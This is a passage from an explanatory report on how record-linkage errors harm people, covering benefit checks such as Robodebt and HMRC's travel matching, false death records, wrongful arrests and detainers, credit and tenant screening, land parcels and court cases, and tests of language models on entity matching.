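| The child was born after the parent's absence | Wrong inference: the absence was irrelevant to the claim |
| The data attributed someone else's journey to the claimant | Wrong link or wrong record, depending on where the mistake began |

Northern Ireland shows how badly incomplete records can affect one group. HMRC investigated 826 claimants there and found 744 of them, or 90%, eligible.

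The National Audit Office mentions "incorrect or misattributed travel records" among the problems that a payroll check might have caught. It did not examine individual claims or assess the quality of the travel data, so the number of false matches is unknown.

The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* describes what looks like a false match. HMRC wrote to a single parent in east Yorkshire, saying that she had moved to Spain. She had never been there, had no passport and had not left the country for three years. She thought the letter was a scam and ignored it until her payment failed to arrive. HMRC reinstated the benefit a week after she got in touch.

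The Home Office may have linked her to another traveller, or someone may have travelled under her identity, as she feared. The cause has not been established. Merged identities in the Home Office's immigration database are another conceivable explanation, but no evidence connects them to the child benefit errors. Biometric Update's *UK struggles with biometric border crossing software* reported that the merged identities had left some people unable to prove their right to work, rent a home or receive state-funded medical treatment.

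A missed match could also make someone appear to have emigrated. Suppose a claimant flies out under her maiden name and returns under her married name. If a program links only the outbound journey to her, she seems to have stayed abroad. In this kind of check, a stricter threshold meant to avoid false matches could therefore wrongly stop some payments by missing return journeys.

### Robodebt: the right person and the wrong sum

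Robodebt did far more damage than the British scheme, mostly without linking anyone to the wrong person. Australia's Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, used it to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11. Before Robodebt, the department already compared the earnings claimants declared with those employers reported to the tax office. According to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), staff then reviewed selected files by hand when the figures differed.

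Under Robodebt, claimants had to go online and explain the discrepancy themselves. If they didn't respond, couldn't explain it or accepted the employer's figure, the system spread the employer's total evenly over a period, according to an extract from the official inquiry republished by Self-Employed Australia. This was often the period of employment the employer had given.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims a benefit that depends on her income in each fortnight. Her employer reports A$26,000 and lists the whole year as her period of employment. Averaging that total over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing. The system would treat A$13,000 as undeclared, although she had declared her income correctly. The tax record belongs to the right woman and its total is accurate, but it was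 a mistake to infer her income in a particular fortnight from that total.

Two official inquiries support this distinction. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* examined the online system launched in 2016. Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reported that the ombudsman considered the underlying data matching to be working well. It did not produce significantly more discrepancies than the earlier manual process. The later Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging, as the department used it, did not produce accurate results. The department could therefore have improved its matching and still sent out the same false debts.

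Robodebt reportedly had a separate fault that did involve linkage. It could count one employer twice if the employer's name differed between the tax data and Centrelink's records. For example, a café worker might declare A$10,000 from "Harbour Café", while the tax office has the same wages under "J. Brown Holdings". If the program treats these as two employers, the worker seems to have earned A$20,000. This missed match produces a false debt even without averaging. None of the findings described here measures how many debts arose this way.

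Both faults meant that claimants had to find the evidence themselves. According to The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017), the ombudsman found the system had in effect shifted complex fact-finding from the department to the individual. A Senate inquiry report published by the Parliament of Australia (2017) covered this under the heading "Reversal of onus of proof". Someone contacted in 2016 about wages from 2010 might have needed payslips from an employer that no longer existed.

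People who still received benefits repaid the supposed debt through deductions. Others had to agree a repayment plan, and if they didn't respond, the department could bring in debt collectors and seize their tax refunds.

In November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The scheme had by then drawn heavy public criticism for about three years. The New Daily (2024) reported that the scheme recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people and was linked to several suicides. In 2020 the government settled a class action for A$1.8 billion.

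### Living people recorded as dead

In the United States, a false death record can quickly cut off a person's pension, health insurance and access to a bank account. Kiplinger's *What Happens When Social Security Thinks You're Dead?* reports that the Social Security Administration processes about 2.9 million death records a year and wrongly records 7,000 to 12,000 living people as dead, or roughly a third of 1% of the records. An audit by the agency's inspector general found 24,219 benefit recipients with false death entries from 2020 to 2024, or about 4,800 a year. The audit figure is probably lower because it leaves out people who weren't receiving benefits.

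Some of these cases are false matches. If a clerk mistypes one digit of a dead person's Social Security number and the new number belongs to a living person, the death goes on that person's record. Others are wrong records, in which a false report of death is matched to the person it names. Kiplinger doesn't separate the two. A program that checked the name and birth date against the number could catch many mistyped digits, but it would accept a false report in which all three agreed.

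Once the death is in the main Social Security database, it passes into the Death Master File, a list that the agency updates weekly and monthly. Banks, credit bureaus, insurers and state tax authorities use the list to update their own files. They can match the Social Security number correctly and still record a living person as dead, because the false death record carries that person's number.

A person wrongly recorded as dead may first learn of the error when a pharmacy refuses a prescription or an expected payment doesn't arrive. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, cancels their cover. Banks may lock their accounts, and credit bureaus may list the person as dead.

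Someone wrongly recorded as dead must visit a Social Security office with original identification to prove they are alive, because the agency doesn't correct these errors by telephone or online. The agency can then issue a letter stating that the death report was a mistake. The person has to show this letter to banks, doctors and credit bureaus to correct many of the records copied from the agency's entry.

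### Rewriting the Social Security files

In *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026), the Social Security Administration announced changes to these records on a scale it had never attempted before. It had added 17 million dates of death, using its own systems and data from the State Department, and filled in missing citizenship information in about 25 million records. It was also correcting 8.5 million more records with inaccurate citizenship entries.

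Accurate death dates help prevent payments in the names of dead people. Money Talks News' *Social Security Database Gets Major Cleanup. Does It Impact You?* (2026) told readers that their benefits would continue as usual, but that would not be true for a living person mistakenly given a death date.

The announcement doesn't describe the matching rule or give the share of changes that were wrong. If the error rate were the same as for ordinary death records, one third of 1%, about 57,000 of the 17 million new death dates would belong to living people. This figure is only an illustration, and the actual rate could be much lower because many of the dates may be for people born so long ago that they are almost certainly dead.

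Outdated citizenship entries in Social Security records caused many of the errors in the SAVE voter checks. If the Social Security Administration properly corrects its 8.5 million inaccurate entries, SAVE should wrongly flag fewer citizens.

However, the 25 million entries that had been blank came from SAVE itself. Each system now relies partly on the other, which makes a false match harder to detect. In a hypothetical case, SAVE could confuse two people with the same name and birth date, and Social Security could copy the wrong citizenship status into one person's record. A later SAVE check against Social Security would then appear to confirm that status, because Social Security's entry came from SAVE.

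The agency has also created a database that covers everyone who has ever had a Social Security number. Gibson (2026), in *'Without the person's consent'*, reports that it contains information ranging from earnings to staff notes on phone calls, and that 23 attorneys general objected to a rule letting the Department of Homeland Security request records. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Opposess Trump Administration’s Plan* (2026) lists the contents in more detail, including parentage, addresses, marriages and benefits. The objections it describes concern privacy, consent and national security rather than false matches.

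As with the shared record for offenders in England and Wales, one false match in this database could mislead every agency that uses it.

### People who seem to be enrolled twice

Agencies also search for people who claim the same benefit in two places. In the United States, states can look for people enrolled twice in food aid or in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The audits and inquiries described here don't measure how often these checks match the wrong person, but in large databases even a low error rate can produce many false matches.

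Suppose two states each have 5 million people enrolled, and 5,000 people are enrolled in both. With the matching rule and varied surnames from the earlier two-group example, a program would make about 10,000 false links and find about 4,290 true matches. In roughly 70% of the double enrollments it reported, the records would belong to two different people.

Adding a Social Security number would remove nearly all of those coincidences, if both states recorded it correctly. But a correct match would still not prove that anyone had claimed twice. Many of the voters Crosscheck flagged had moved, and someone who moves may likewise apply in the new state while the old state leaves their enrolment open. Cancelling the wrong enrolment could leave that person without cover.

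### What the agencies gain

The British travel checks did find many people who were not entitled to child benefit. In the pilot, 61% of enquiries found an ineligible claimant, compared with 50% in HMRC's other child benefit checks. The first rollout saved an estimated £60 million, or about £6,500 for each claimant found ineligible. HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year. It also forecast a return of about £14 for every £1 spent over five years, although Marks has since told Parliament that the savings will be lower than first estimated.

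By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, an average of about £63. This low total is weak evidence that the scheme did little harm, because HMRC paid only people who could show financial loss or distress. HMRC also handled more than 22,500 calls about the first rollout.

HMRC's main defence is that it would otherwise have to ask every claimant to confirm their eligibility regularly. A parent may have no contact with HMRC between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. By matching travel records, HMRC only had to contact fewer than 2% of claimants, and the rest had no forms to fill in.

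Linking records can also help claimants. The payroll check restored 5,327 payments without requiring those parents to prove anything, because their wages were already on file. It worked less well for self-employed people, who aren't covered by payroll records and had to prove by other means that they lived in the UK.

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026. They now begin with payroll data and cover flights, ferries and trains. HMRC now stops a payment only if the claimant fails to respond within a month. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed enquiries concerned ineligible claimants, and that share will rise if ineligible cases again take longer to close.

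## What happens when police, watchlists and background checks match the wrong person?

A false match in a police database can put someone in jail. An officer who stops a person can search for their name and date of birth, and a program compares these with the names, aliases and birth dates on arrest warrants. A jail can send an inmate's fingerprints to national databases, and immigration officials can respond with a detainer, a request to hold the person past their release date. Banks compare customers with sanctions lists, and landlords buy reports from companies that search court records for convictions and evictions.

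A hit in any of these searches means only that some details agree. Suppose a database holds warrants for a million people. The table shows how many of those people would agree by chance with one person who isn't wanted, using the name frequencies from the earlier example of two files of a million records each.

| Details that must agree | Common surname | Rare surname |
|---|---|---|
| Surname | 10,000 | 10 |
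| First name and surname | 200 | 0.2 |
| Surname and date of birth | 0.4 | 0.0004 |
| First name, surname and date of birth | 0.008 | 0.000008 |

Even if all three details had to agree, searches for 100,000 innocent people with common surnames would return about 800 false hits.

In American law, an arrest on a warrant can be lawful even if police have the wrong person. The usual test is whether the officer reasonably and in good faith believed that the person arrested was the one named in the warrant. The Ninth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, ruled that prosecutors could use a handgun police had found even if the man arrested was the wrong person, because the officer and a dispatcher had taken reasonable steps to identify him. In the Ninth Circuit's *Hayes v. County of Kern* (2025), deputies had arrested Charles Hayes on another man's warrant, and he was extradited to California.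 His identification matched the name, birth date, weight and race in the warrant, according to Midpage's *Hayes v. County of Kern* (2025), a case summary. He protested several times that they had the wrong man, but the court ruled for the deputies and the county. One judge disagreed about a claim against a booking clerk.

No court document or complaint described here attributes a false match to a language model. The matches came from simple rules and from earlier mistakes in the records. Wrongful arrests after face recognition are a separate problem, because that software matches images rather than records.

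### A name on a sanctions list

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in Dublin, California. The dealership ran a credit check, and a salesman told him he was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car. His wife had to buy it in her name.

The credit report came from TransUnion, one of the three largest American credit reporting agencies. It carried an alert that Ramirez's name matched the sanctions list kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), the report gave his birth year as 1976 and his middle initial as L. It also listed the two supposed matches as Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, born in the 1960s. The report therefore contained evidence against the match, but the salesman refused to check further.

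For sanctions alerts, TransUnion's software compared only first and last names. At first it also accepted similar spellings, so "Cortez" matched "Cortes". For other information, such as tax liens and bankruptcies, TransUnion required at least one more identifier, such as an address or a birth date. It didn't require one for the alerts because it believed that credit reporting law didn't cover alerts based on a list stored by an outside company.

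Another appeals court rejected that argument in 2010, in a case Sandra Cortez brought after a false alert delayed her for hours at a car dealership. The court said a jury could reasonably expect TransUnion to compare birth dates. TransUnion instead began requiring first and last names to match exactly, which cut its false-positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. If the 0.5% is a share of the people checked, a million credit checks would still produce about 5,000 false alerts. TransUnion had no data showing that even one of its alerts was correct, so its false discovery rate, the share of alerts that are wrong, could have been close to 100% even with a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

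Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had asked TransUnion for their credit file between January and July 2011 and received a letter about the alert. This number excludes other people TransUnion flagged. A jury awarded the group more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court divided these people by whether anyone outside TransUnion had received the alert. During those seven months, TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential creditors. The court held, five to four, that those 1,853 people had suffered a real harm, similar to defamation, and could seek damages over the matching. TransUnion argued that the alerts weren't false because they only described a "potential match", but the court thought that being labelled a potential terrorist was harmful enough.

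The other 6,332 could not seek damages in federal court. The majority compared an alert that stays in a company's database to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. The plaintiffs argued that TransUnion had probably sent out many of these reports too, because the agreed figures covered only seven of the 46 months at issue. The court called this "a serious argument" but said the plaintiffs should have proved it at trial. Four justices dissented. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Clarence Thomas objected that Congress had decided such conduct deserved a remedy.

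The ruling limits who can recover damages for a false match, but the court did not hold that the match was acceptable. Courts may still issue orders to prevent future harm if the danger is imminent and substantial.

### Two men named Peter Brown

Peter Sean Brown is an American citizen, born in Philadelphia in 1968. In April 2018, the sheriff's office in Monroe County, Florida, jailed him for violating probation and sent his fingerprints to the FBI. A further check against Department of Homeland Security databases returned a "possible match" to immigration records.

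According to *Brown v. Ramsay* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, an officer from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) then looked Brown up in several databases but did not interview him. In one database, the first page of his profile had comments distinguishing two men: Peter Davis Brown, a noncitizen with a final deportation order, and Peter Sean Brown, a citizen. According to the comments, ICE had confused the two in 2005 and held Peter Sean Brown in New Jersey for nearly a day, and his "photos and prints" had been "used in error".

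ICE issued a detainer the next day anyway. The form listed "biometric confirmation" of identity as one of two grounds. The earlier mix-up may explain this, because if Brown's fingerprints were still attached to the other man's record, a search could match them perfectly and return the wrong person. The ruling does not establish whether that happened.

Over the next three weeks, Brown repeatedly told jail staff that he was a citizen. They replied to one written complaint that "It is not up to us to determine the validity of the ICE hold." He twice called the number that ICE printed on the form for people in his position. One call reached a loop of recorded messages, and nobody answered the other. The jail's database listed his citizenship and place of birth, but the jail enforced every detainer without checking anything beyond the forms. An ICE official later testified that the agency could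 have investigated and cancelled the detainer if the jail had called.

On 26 April, a judge ordered Brown's release, but the jail kept him for ICE and handed him over that night. The next day, ICE staff interviewed him, looked at his birth certificate and let him go. A friend had sent the certificate to an ICE agent, according to *Brown v. Ramsay*, a summary by the ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group that helped bring his case.

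In May 2025, the court ruled that the sheriff's office had violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable seizures. The ruling covers only the hours after the release order, because the jail had lawful grounds to hold Brown until then. Under the ruling, the jail can choose how to check a claim of citizenship, for instance by calling ICE or looking at its own records, but it cannot lawfully do nothing. The parties settled that August. When Brown first sued, the sheriff told WLRN, a Florida radio station, that he had already ordered staff to pass such claims on to ICE.

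### A false alias in Honolulu

Joshua Spriestersbach spent two years and eight months in custody for crimes committed by Thomas Castleberry. In *Spriestersbach v. State of Hawaii*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii describes how the two men's records became connected, relying largely on Spriestersbach's own testimony. In 2009, a court issued a warrant for Castleberry. Two years later, a Honolulu police officer found Spriestersbach, who was homeless and has a mental health disability, asleep on a stairwell. He gave only his grandfather's surname, Castleberry, and the officer arrested him on the warrant. Spriestersbach was later released without appearing in court.

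When police arrested Spriestersbach in January 2015 for sleeping in a park, their records already listed his name as an alias of Castleberry. This time they compared fingerprints, saw that he was not Castleberry and released him. He alleged in his lawsuit that they didn't correct the alias (Honolulu Civil Beat, 2026).

In May 2017, he was arrested after falling asleep while waiting in line for food. He testified that he gave the arresting officer his full name, birth date and Social Security number. Because of the false alias, his correct name now led to Castleberry's warrant. The alias joined the two men's files, as the "bridge" records described earlier do. The Miami Herald reported that, according to the lawsuit, the men had different birth dates and Social Security numbers, although they were born in the same year. Either difference would have been strong evidence against the match.

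Spriestersbach spent four months in jail and then more than two years in the state psychiatric hospital. According to the complaint, staff took his denials that he was Castleberry as a sign of delusion, which made the error much harder to correct. Honolulu Civil Beat's *How The Victim Of Mistaken Identity Was Finally Let Out* (2022) credits a doctor at the hospital with working out who he was. He was released in January 2020.

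Two years later, Spriestersbach asked a federal judge to order Honolulu to remove the alias. After he filed, the police added warnings to their case system that officers must not arrest either man on the other's warrants. But the state's criminal records database, its public website and the courts' case files were separate systems that the police didn't control. The police could only write to the agency in charge of the state database and ask for a correction. A state court separately ordered the removal of Spriestersbach's records from Castleberry's criminal case.

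The judge refused the order. Another wrongful arrest would be an irreparable harm, but Spriestersbach had not shown that one was imminent, because he had left Hawaii and had no specific plans to return. In March 2026, the city council approved $975,000 to settle his claims. The Hawaii State Legislature's *HB2250*, a bill to fund legal settlements, listed another $200,000 for his claim against the public defender's office.

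### How often does this happen?

There appears to be no national count of Americans arrested on someone else's warrant or held on someone else's detainer. The ABA Journal, a magazine for lawyers, cites a 2011 *Los Angeles Times* investigation that described nearly 1,500 incidents of mistaken identity. That many incidents shows that such errors are not isolated, but calculating a rate would also require the number of people arrested on warrants. The Florida judge quoted an earlier ruling that citizens are "frequently held" on detainers, but gave no figure.

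Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often these mistakes happen. A person has little reason to sue if fingerprints clear up the mistake and police release them after an hour. People who are homeless or seriously ill may be unable to sue even after a long detention. The cases that reach court therefore tend to be those where several people missed a chance to correct the error.

The ABA Journal also describes a man named Garcia, whom officials wrongly identified as the subject of a Los Angeles warrant while he was in jail for drunk driving in another county. The court thought extra checks would have been easier in jail than during an arrest in the street. They would also have been easier for Brown and Spriestersbach, who were in custody long enough for someone to compare a birth certificate or fingerprints.

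### Loose matching in tenant screening

A landlord who orders a background check usually sees the finished report but not the rule that linked the applicant to a criminal record. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has described some of these rules in its legal complaints.

RealPage, a tenant screening company, required the last name to match exactly but allowed looser agreement on the first name, middle name or date of birth. In the FTC's example, its system would match an applicant named Anthony Jones, born on 15 October 1967, to the criminal records of Antony, Antonio and Antoinette Jones with the same birth date. According to the National Law Review's account of the complaint, RealPage began with a broad search, applied only limited filters and had no procedure for checking the accuracy of the results.

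If an applicant's names are as common as those in the table, about 200 strangers in a file of a million records would meet this rule on their names alone. Accepting similar first names would add more strangers.

AppFolio, which sells reports to property managers, obtained its criminal and eviction records from another company. The FTC alleged that AppFolio generally relied on that vendor's procedures, although it knew little about them and the vendor had disclaimed responsibility for accuracy (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2020). The FTC's complaint gives less detail about the matching rule than about its results, which allegedly included reports containing records of people with a different name or birth date. Chopra (2020), then an FTC commissioner, stressed that some of the names were completely different, not just misspellings or nicknames. AppFolio (2020) paid $4.25 million without admitting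 wrongdoing and said that its matching was designed for "maximum possible accuracy".

The most recent case involves missed matches as well. In July 2026, the FTC announced a proposed $2.25 million settlement with RentGrow, subject to a judge's approval. Rock Fusco & Connelly's *FTC Settlement Puts Tenant-Screening Accuracy in Focus* describes an allegation that some reports listed the same criminal or eviction case more than once. If a program doesn't recognise that two entries describe one case, a tenant with a single eviction appears to have two.

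RentGrow also allegedly withheld from applicants some of the evidence behind its links. According to Compliance Alliance, it bought old addresses and middle names from a LexisNexis service, used them to match criminal and eviction records, and did not name that source to applicants who asked. If the service had wrongly listed a stranger's old address under an applicant's name, the stranger's eviction could match on name and address. The applicant could then dispute the eviction without discovering the wrong address that caused the link.

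The companies settled these allegations, so the claims were never proven at trial. They also don't establish what share of reports contained someone else's record, but they show that a false match can come from a rule that works as its designers intended.

### Mistaken releases and missed warnings

Better linkage could have shortened Spriestersbach's detention. Castleberry had left Hawaii in 2009 and later went to prison in Alaska, according to the Miami Herald. Once Castleberry was jailed in Alaska, a correct link between Hawaii's warrant and Alaska's prison records would have shown that the man in Honolulu was someone else.

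Prisons can also release people who should stay in custody when a match is missed. Suppose a man is in prison under one name, and a court order to hold him for a second case uses another name or spelling. If no one connects the two records, staff may release him when his first sentence ends. They may also miss a warning that he has threatened a former partner.

A program that looks for such orders would make false matches too. Suppose a prison service releases 10,000 people a year, and 20 of them should stay in custody because of an order under another name. If the program finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, or about 50 people, then about three in four flags concern the wrong person. Those 50 people may never notice if staff compare fingerprints before the release date, but if the flag alone delays a release, the prison would hold them unlawfully.

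The Ministry of Justice's shared offender record is meant to connect files across agencies, and it links them with Splink's statistical model rather than a language model. British ministers have also proposed using AI after a series of mistaken prison releases. "AI" could mean a language model that reads court paperwork, a program that calculates release dates or a conventional matcher, so the proposal is not evidence that a language model decides which records belong to a prisoner.

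The same caution applies to immigration enforcement platforms that combine databases and score how likely an address is to be current, because calling a platform AI doesn't reveal how it links people's records. The score also doesn't measure whether the address belongs to the right person. If the platform has attached a stranger's address to someone's profile, recent bills sent there could raise the score, because the stranger does live there.

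Language models could help with evidence that conventional programs ignore, such as the comments about the two Peter Browns. A model could detect that a new detainer conflicts with those comments and warn the officer. But ICE officers had already opened the database, where those comments appeared on the first page, and they issued the detainer anyway. Another warning might have made no difference unless it also blocked the detainer until someone resolved the conflict.

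## How do parcels and court cases come to be confused?

A person who moves or marries is still the same person, but a government can split one parcel of land into two or merge two into one. Each court also decides for itself what to count as one case. The offices that keep the records often disagree about what counts as the same parcel or case.

### Parcels that change and cases that overlap

A cadastre is the official inventory of land. *Open source based cadastral information system* (2012) quotes the surveyors' federation FIG, which describes it as parcel shapes linked to records of rights, ownership and often value. *A Visual Analytics System for Profiling Urban Land Use Evolution* (Santos, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021) compared 22 releases of New York City's tax lot map and found that about 8% of the shapes changed from one release to the next. Manhattan and Brooklyn have more than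 320,000 lots, so that would be about 26,000 changes per release. Some lots had split or merged, while in other cases the city had only corrected its drawing. Two drawings of the same lot sometimes overlapped by less than half.

Parcel numbers change too. The Pima County Treasurer in Arizona warns people who buy tax debts that one property may have different parcel numbers in different years. If the land was once part of a larger property, unpaid taxes on the larger property may also take priority over the debt they are buying.

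Several parcels may share an address, so an address can't replace the parcel number. In a case before the Indiana Court of Appeals (2023), a tax sale certificate gave a condominium's street address without the unit number, which appeared only in the parcel description next to it ("Unit 3B in Building 10"). A building may also match more than one parcel. *Housing Potential Common Data Model and City Digital Twin* (2026) found no available data connecting Toronto's buildings to parcels, so the researchers overlaid two maps, which placed some buildings on several properties.

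Even an accurate map can't distinguish rights to different layers of the same land. A separate opinion published by the West Virginia Judiciary (2023) describes a landowner who sold the coal under a tract in 1928 and kept everything else. The assessor billed the owner for "the surface", and the owner paid. After someone found oil and gas there, a prosecutor asked whether the owner had forfeited them by never paying a separate tax.

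One arrest can lead to several charges and more than one court case number. New Orleans defendants usually start in Magistrate Court and move to Criminal District Court if prosecutors file formal charges. *From Docket Minutes to Case Trajectories* (Hosseini Sereshgi, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two courts number cases separately and that no public identifier connects them. Prosecutors may also refuse one charge in a case and pursue another. In Indiana, arrests, prosecutors' decisions and court outcomes come from three systems, and outcomes arrive about seven months after arrests, according to state police notes reproduced in *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026). A search during those months could find an arrest with no outcome, even if a court has already dismissed the case.

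### A lot divided in two

Suppose Ana Ruiz owns lot 40, which covers 2,000 square metres at 12 Mill Road. Her house stands on the western part and an old barn on the eastern part. In April, inspectors order the demolition of "the unsafe building on lot 40", meaning the barn. In May she sells the eastern part to Ben Okafor, and the land registry replaces lot 40 with lots 41 and 42. The tax office keeps using the old number until January.

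| Record | Parcel number | Address | Owner | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demolition order, April | 40 | 12 Mill Road | Ana Ruiz | Not given |
| Tax bill for the year | 40 | 12 Mill Road | Ana Ruiz | 2,000 m² |
| Title, May | 41 | 12 Mill Road | Ana Ruiz | 1,200 m² |
| Title, May | 42 | 12 Mill Road | Ben Okafor | 800 m² |

A program that compares owners and addresses would link the demolition order to lot 41, where the house is. If it compared only addresses, it would link lot 40 to both new lots, and transitive closure would then merge Ruiz's land with Okafor's. Lot 40 would act as a bridge record even though its details were complete and correct in April.

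A language model can answer only "same" or "different", but lot 41 is 60% of the former lot 40. Either answer could cause an error, even with the default of "same" that Smith and colleagues used. If the model treats the new parcel number as a conflict, it cuts lot 41 off from its tax history. If it treats the new number as a renumbering, it may attach the demolition order to Ruiz's house.

The match here should depend on parcel geometry and date. The barn's coordinates fall inside lot 42, so the order now concerns Okafor's land. The database also needs to record that lots 41 and 42 replaced lot 40 in May. A rule that linked any two shapes overlapping by at least half would connect lot 40 to lot 41 and lose the history of lot 42.

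The delay in the example is realistic. The Ashtabula County Auditor's *Parcel Splits and Combinations and How Tax Bills are Affected* says that since 2024 the Ohio county has shown a split in its records only from the following tax year. Keeping both the old and new numbers on the tax roll for the same year can cause more serious trouble. The Louisiana Court of Appeal (1905) called this "dual assessment", in which an assessor lists a property twice in one year for the same tax. Ruiz and Okafor could pay their new bills while the tax on lot 40 appears unpaid, and the tax office could then put their land up for sale.

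In *Bender v. Bailey*, another Louisiana case, the court said that a collector cannot sell land once anyone has paid the tax on it. But an owner who relies on this rule has to show that both entries describe the same land, so a missed match is as dangerous here as a false one. In a similar case before the West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals (2022), an owner argued that "parcel 72", which someone had bought at a tax sale, had never existed separately from parcel 71, on which she had paid all the taxes.

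### Two defendants, one case number

Suppose police arrest Dana Cole and Marcus Reed for the same burglary, and a court opens case 24-0871 against both. Reed pleads guilty, and the prosecutor drops the charge against Cole. One table lists the defendants by case number, and another lists the outcomes by case number without the defendants' names.

If a program joins the tables by case number, it pairs every defendant in a case with every outcome in that case. Two of the four pairs here are wrong, and one of them gives Cole a conviction for burglary. A program that automatically seals dropped charges might then not clear Cole's record. With five defendants and five different outcomes, 20 of the 25 pairs would be wrong.

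Statistical linkage can make the same mistake. In a file of 100,000 cases, two unrelated records have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of sharing a case number, so agreement adds about 16.5 points of match weight. But co-defendants always share their case number, so it can't help tell them apart. The OpenSanctions prompt would do no better, since an entry without a person's name doesn't conflict with either defendant.

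The program should therefore match records by docket number only in combination with the court and the defendant, because two courts may use the same number and one case can end differently for each defendant. If a defendant faces several charges, the program also needs the charge number.

If the clerk's entry leaves out the defendant's name, no matching rule can recover it. Hosseini Sereshgi and colleagues dropped all cases with several defendants for this reason. They linked the remaining cases across the two courts with simple rules based on case numbers cited in arrest records and clerks' notes. They checked by hand how the program had labelled court events, such as pleas, in 100 entries and found no errors, but this check did not test whether the program had linked the right cases.

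Their data also show why similar wording is poor evidence. The 130,640 cases contained only 2,137 different charge names, which meant that many unrelated defendants had identical charges. Clerks wrote the same event in dozens of ways. A finding of probable cause, for instance, could appear as "CFPRC" or "P.C."

### Tests on addresses and places

None of the studies described here tested a language model on official land parcels. The clearest false match rate for addresses comes from *Methods for Matching English Language Addresses* (2024), which trained a smaller neural network on artificial data and tested it on 100 pairs of real addresses from Companies House, the British company register. Only three pairs referred to the same building. The network found 80% of the true matches on average, but its precision was about 15%. Its accuracy of 71.8% implies a false match rate of roughly 28%.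 These figures are very imprecise because the test used so few pairs.

Wijegunarathna, Stock and Jones (2025), in *Omni Geometry Representation Learning vs Large Language Models for Geospatial Entity Resolution*, tested the language model Llama-3-8B on map records from five regions of New Zealand, with about 30 non-matches for every match. Given a simple question and no examples, the model had an F1 between 0.59 and 0.76. After training on labelled pairs with the same question, it scored between 0.81 and 0.95. The paper reports F1 but not false match rates.

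Examples in the prompt sometimes increased false matches. On one set of Toronto businesses, the model's F1 was 0.78 with four randomly chosen examples but 0.27 with two matches and two non-matches. Most pairs in the test were non-matches, and the researchers think the balanced examples made the model answer "yes" too often.

Different places can have similar names and locations, such as a cemetery and the road named after it. A shop inside a mall may have the same coordinates as the mall. Conversely, two databases placed Aoraki/Mount Cook National Park at points more than 7 km apart, although their outlines of it were almost identical. The researchers' matcher, Omni, compares outlines as well as text. When they removed the part that reads outlines, its F1 fell by about two to six points in the New Zealand regions.

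Language models are poor at comparing shapes from raw coordinates. Han, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Integrate Spatial Data?*, asked five models whether two lines on a map represented the same sidewalk. The models averaged about 60% accuracy. When other software first calculated the overlap and angle between the lines, the best model reached 96%, the same as a well-tuned fixed rule. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better, but an agency can calculate the overlap of two parcels without a language model.

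Place names can also cause a model to miss a match. *Cost-Efficient RAG for Entity Matching with LLMs* (2026) describes a model that failed to match two listings for one restaurant at 67 North Raymond Avenue because one gave the city as Los Angeles and the other as Pasadena. The model matched them after the researchers supplied the fact that Pasadena is in Los Angeles County.

Many agencies convert addresses to coordinates with a geocoder, which is usually not a language model. Gaere and von Wangenheim (2026), in *MESSY STREETS*, tested twelve geocoders on untidy addresses from websites. Google Maps returned a location for every address, but only 88.3% of them fell in the same map cell as the reference point. Each cell measured about 1.2 by 0.6 km. A cell that size can contain hundreds of parcels, so a result counted as correct may still be on a neighbour's land.

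### Matching the owner instead

Owners' names are a limited check because they identify people and companies rather than land. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of consumer credit, used a simple rule that counted someone as a homeowner if their surname closely resembled that of any owner at their address. The rule would count an adult son living in his parents' house and miss someone who owns a home through a company.

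Shortening company names can also cause false matches. In *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (2026), a language model used to shorten organisations' names mistakenly turned "Utah Pathology" into "Utah Neurological". It also shortened "360 NW 27TH STREET TENANT LLC" to "360 NW 27TH STREET", which could merge a tenant with the building's owner in a property database. These are selected examples, so they don't give an error rate.

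A language model can also introduce errors before any matching starts. In *Household Movement Detection in Mixed-Format Occupancy Data Using LLM-Based Entity Resolution*, Oguri, Talburt and Cakmak (2026) had a small model pick out names from 6,000 invented records of people and addresses. It was right 97.4% of the time, leaving about 160 records with a wrong name. Other software then compared the names and addresses.

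### Linking incidents without names

There is just as little evidence on language models for court and police records. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) had models read 2,977 British police incident logs, but the researchers had already joined the entries by incident number. Britain's Ministry of Justice links court records with Splink, and Real World Data Science mentions its use for matching court cases but gives no error rates.

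The nearest measurement is of statistical linkage, in *Probabilistic Record Linkage of Two Gun Violence Data Sets* (Horng, Yin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used fastLink to link 36,245 records from the Gun Violence Archive, which gives exact locations, to 30,592 from a federal system that describes victims. Within each state, the program compared only city, zip code, date and number of people killed, and it made 27,420 links. The researchers could check 942 of these against written descriptions, and judged 849 right, 72 wrong and 21 impossible to determine.

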